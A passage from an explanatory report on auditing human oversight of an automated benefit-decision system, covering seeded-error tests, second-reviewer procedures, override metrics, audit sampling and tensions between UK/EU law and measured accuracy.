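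The agency can also find out whether review helps, with less work, by checking a sample of real overrides. Review raises accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right, whatever the accuracy of the system. At the rates in the test, about 57 per cent would be right. If senior officers checked 300 real overrides and found this share, the likely range for the true share would be about 52 to 63 per cent, all of it above half. The senior officers should not know which answer came from the system and which from the original officer, since they might side with a colleague. This method cannot reveal errors that officers missed, so the agency still needs the seeded errors.

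### Making the test realistic

The result also depends on which errors the auditor plants. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people caught 82 per cent of the errors with wrong digits but only 31 per cent of those that required knowledge of the rules. At those rates, officers would catch about 120 of 200 planted errors, or 60 per cent, if 114 had wrong digits and 86 required knowledge of the rules. If most of the system's real mistakes are about rules, such as treating overtime as regular pay, officers will catch far fewer than 60 per cent of them. The auditor should therefore plant errors copied from successful appeals and report a separate rate for each kind.

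Officers who know they are taking a test will probably read more carefully. A third of the test cases are wrong, so presenting them together would also make errors look unusually common. If the 600 cases were spread over 20 working days, they would be only 1 per cent of the agency's 60,000 decisions, and officers would be unlikely to recognise them. Managers should tell officers in advance that test cases exist, but not which ones they are, because secret tests could make officers suspect a trap and override more often than usual.

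Six cases per officer are too few to judge any one officer, since someone who handles two errors and misses both may have been unlucky. The group average can also hide large differences between officers, as it did among the bail judges. Finding the officers whose overrides help would take many more cases per person.

### Second reviewers and work without the system

For decisions with serious consequences, the EDPS recommends that more than one person check each case independently, and that the agency have a fixed procedure for resolving disagreements. The choice of procedure can matter more than adding a second officer. The following figures are for 10,000 outputs from the system that is 90 per cent accurate, assuming that each officer has the override rates from the test and that the two make mistakes independently.

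| When the agency changes the output | Errors corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One officer reviews and objects | 600 | 450 | 91.5% |
| Two review and either objects | 840 | 878 | 89.6% |
| Two review and both object | 360 | 23 | 93.4% |

If one objection is enough, adding a second officer makes the results worse than having no review. If both must object, accuracy rises, but the agency misses 640 of the 1,000 errors. Real officers also share blind spots. If neither knows the rule on overtime, the second will not catch what the first missed, and the benefit of either procedure will be smaller than in the table.

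Some errors are serious enough to justify a less accurate procedure. The AI Act requires two people to confirm a remote biometric identification, such as a match from a facial recognition camera, before anyone acts on it, so a single objection blocks the match. This will leave some people unidentified but reduces the risk of arresting the wrong person. The law can exempt the police and border authorities from this requirement.

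The EDPS also recommends testing officers regularly without the system. The housing agency could give each officer a few files each month with the recommendation hidden. Her accuracy on these files shows whether she can still calculate an income, which gives early warning of the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. The agency can also compare how often her answers match the system's with the recommendation shown and with it hidden. If the two rates are 95 and 70 per cent, the system is strongly affecting her decisions, and a court might find that she draws strongly on it.

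### Keeping records without distorting them

The EDPS recommends recording and analysing every override. The housing agency can record approvals in the same detail as overrides and keep the analysis separate from performance appraisals, so that officers do not become afraid to disagree, as the Polish counsellors were. This approach is consistent with the checklist, under which agencies should look for the causes of a failure rather than for scapegoats.

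The EDPS's suggested performance measures include the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides. Either could mislead a manager who used it as a target, because officers can raise both by objecting to almost everything. The EDPS's examples do not include a measure of how many correct decisions officers overturn. An agency should report the two rates from the seeded test together and should not set a target for overrides.

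The EDPS also proposes auditing a fixed share of past decisions, such as 10 per cent. For the housing agency this would mean 300 files a day, or the full-time work of ten officers. The agency could audit far fewer files, because the precision of a random sample depends mostly on its size and hardly on the share of decisions it covers. A sample of 400 files would estimate an error rate of 10 per cent to within about 3 percentage points, whether it came from one day's decisions or a month's. The sample should include grants as well as refusals, since claimants rarely complain about money they should not have received.

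The EDPS recommends reviewing the oversight procedure whenever the system changes, and the agency should repeat the audit at the same time.

### When the law and the measurements disagree

An agency can pass the legal tests but fail the audit because its officers introduce more errors than they correct. This can happen even if the officers have time, training and authority and read every file, and the ICO's five criteria would not reveal it. An agency that does well in the audit can also fail the legal tests. In the simple model, officers helped most when they reviewed only the doubtful cases, but the remaining decisions would then be solely automated in law because no human was involved in them.

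In the UK, the agency can generally let the system decide the remaining cases if it provides the safeguards and does not use sensitive data. In the EU, it would normally need a law that authorises the automated decisions. Until legislators pass one, the agency may have to keep a review that lowers accuracy, or improve the review enough to pass both tests.

Suppose the British version of the agency sends its officers the 600 most doubtful cases a day. At 12 minutes each, these cases would occupy 20 of the 100 officers. The other 80 could handle requests for human intervention. If each request took an hour, they could hear 480 claimants a day, including the warehouse worker with her payslips from July to November.
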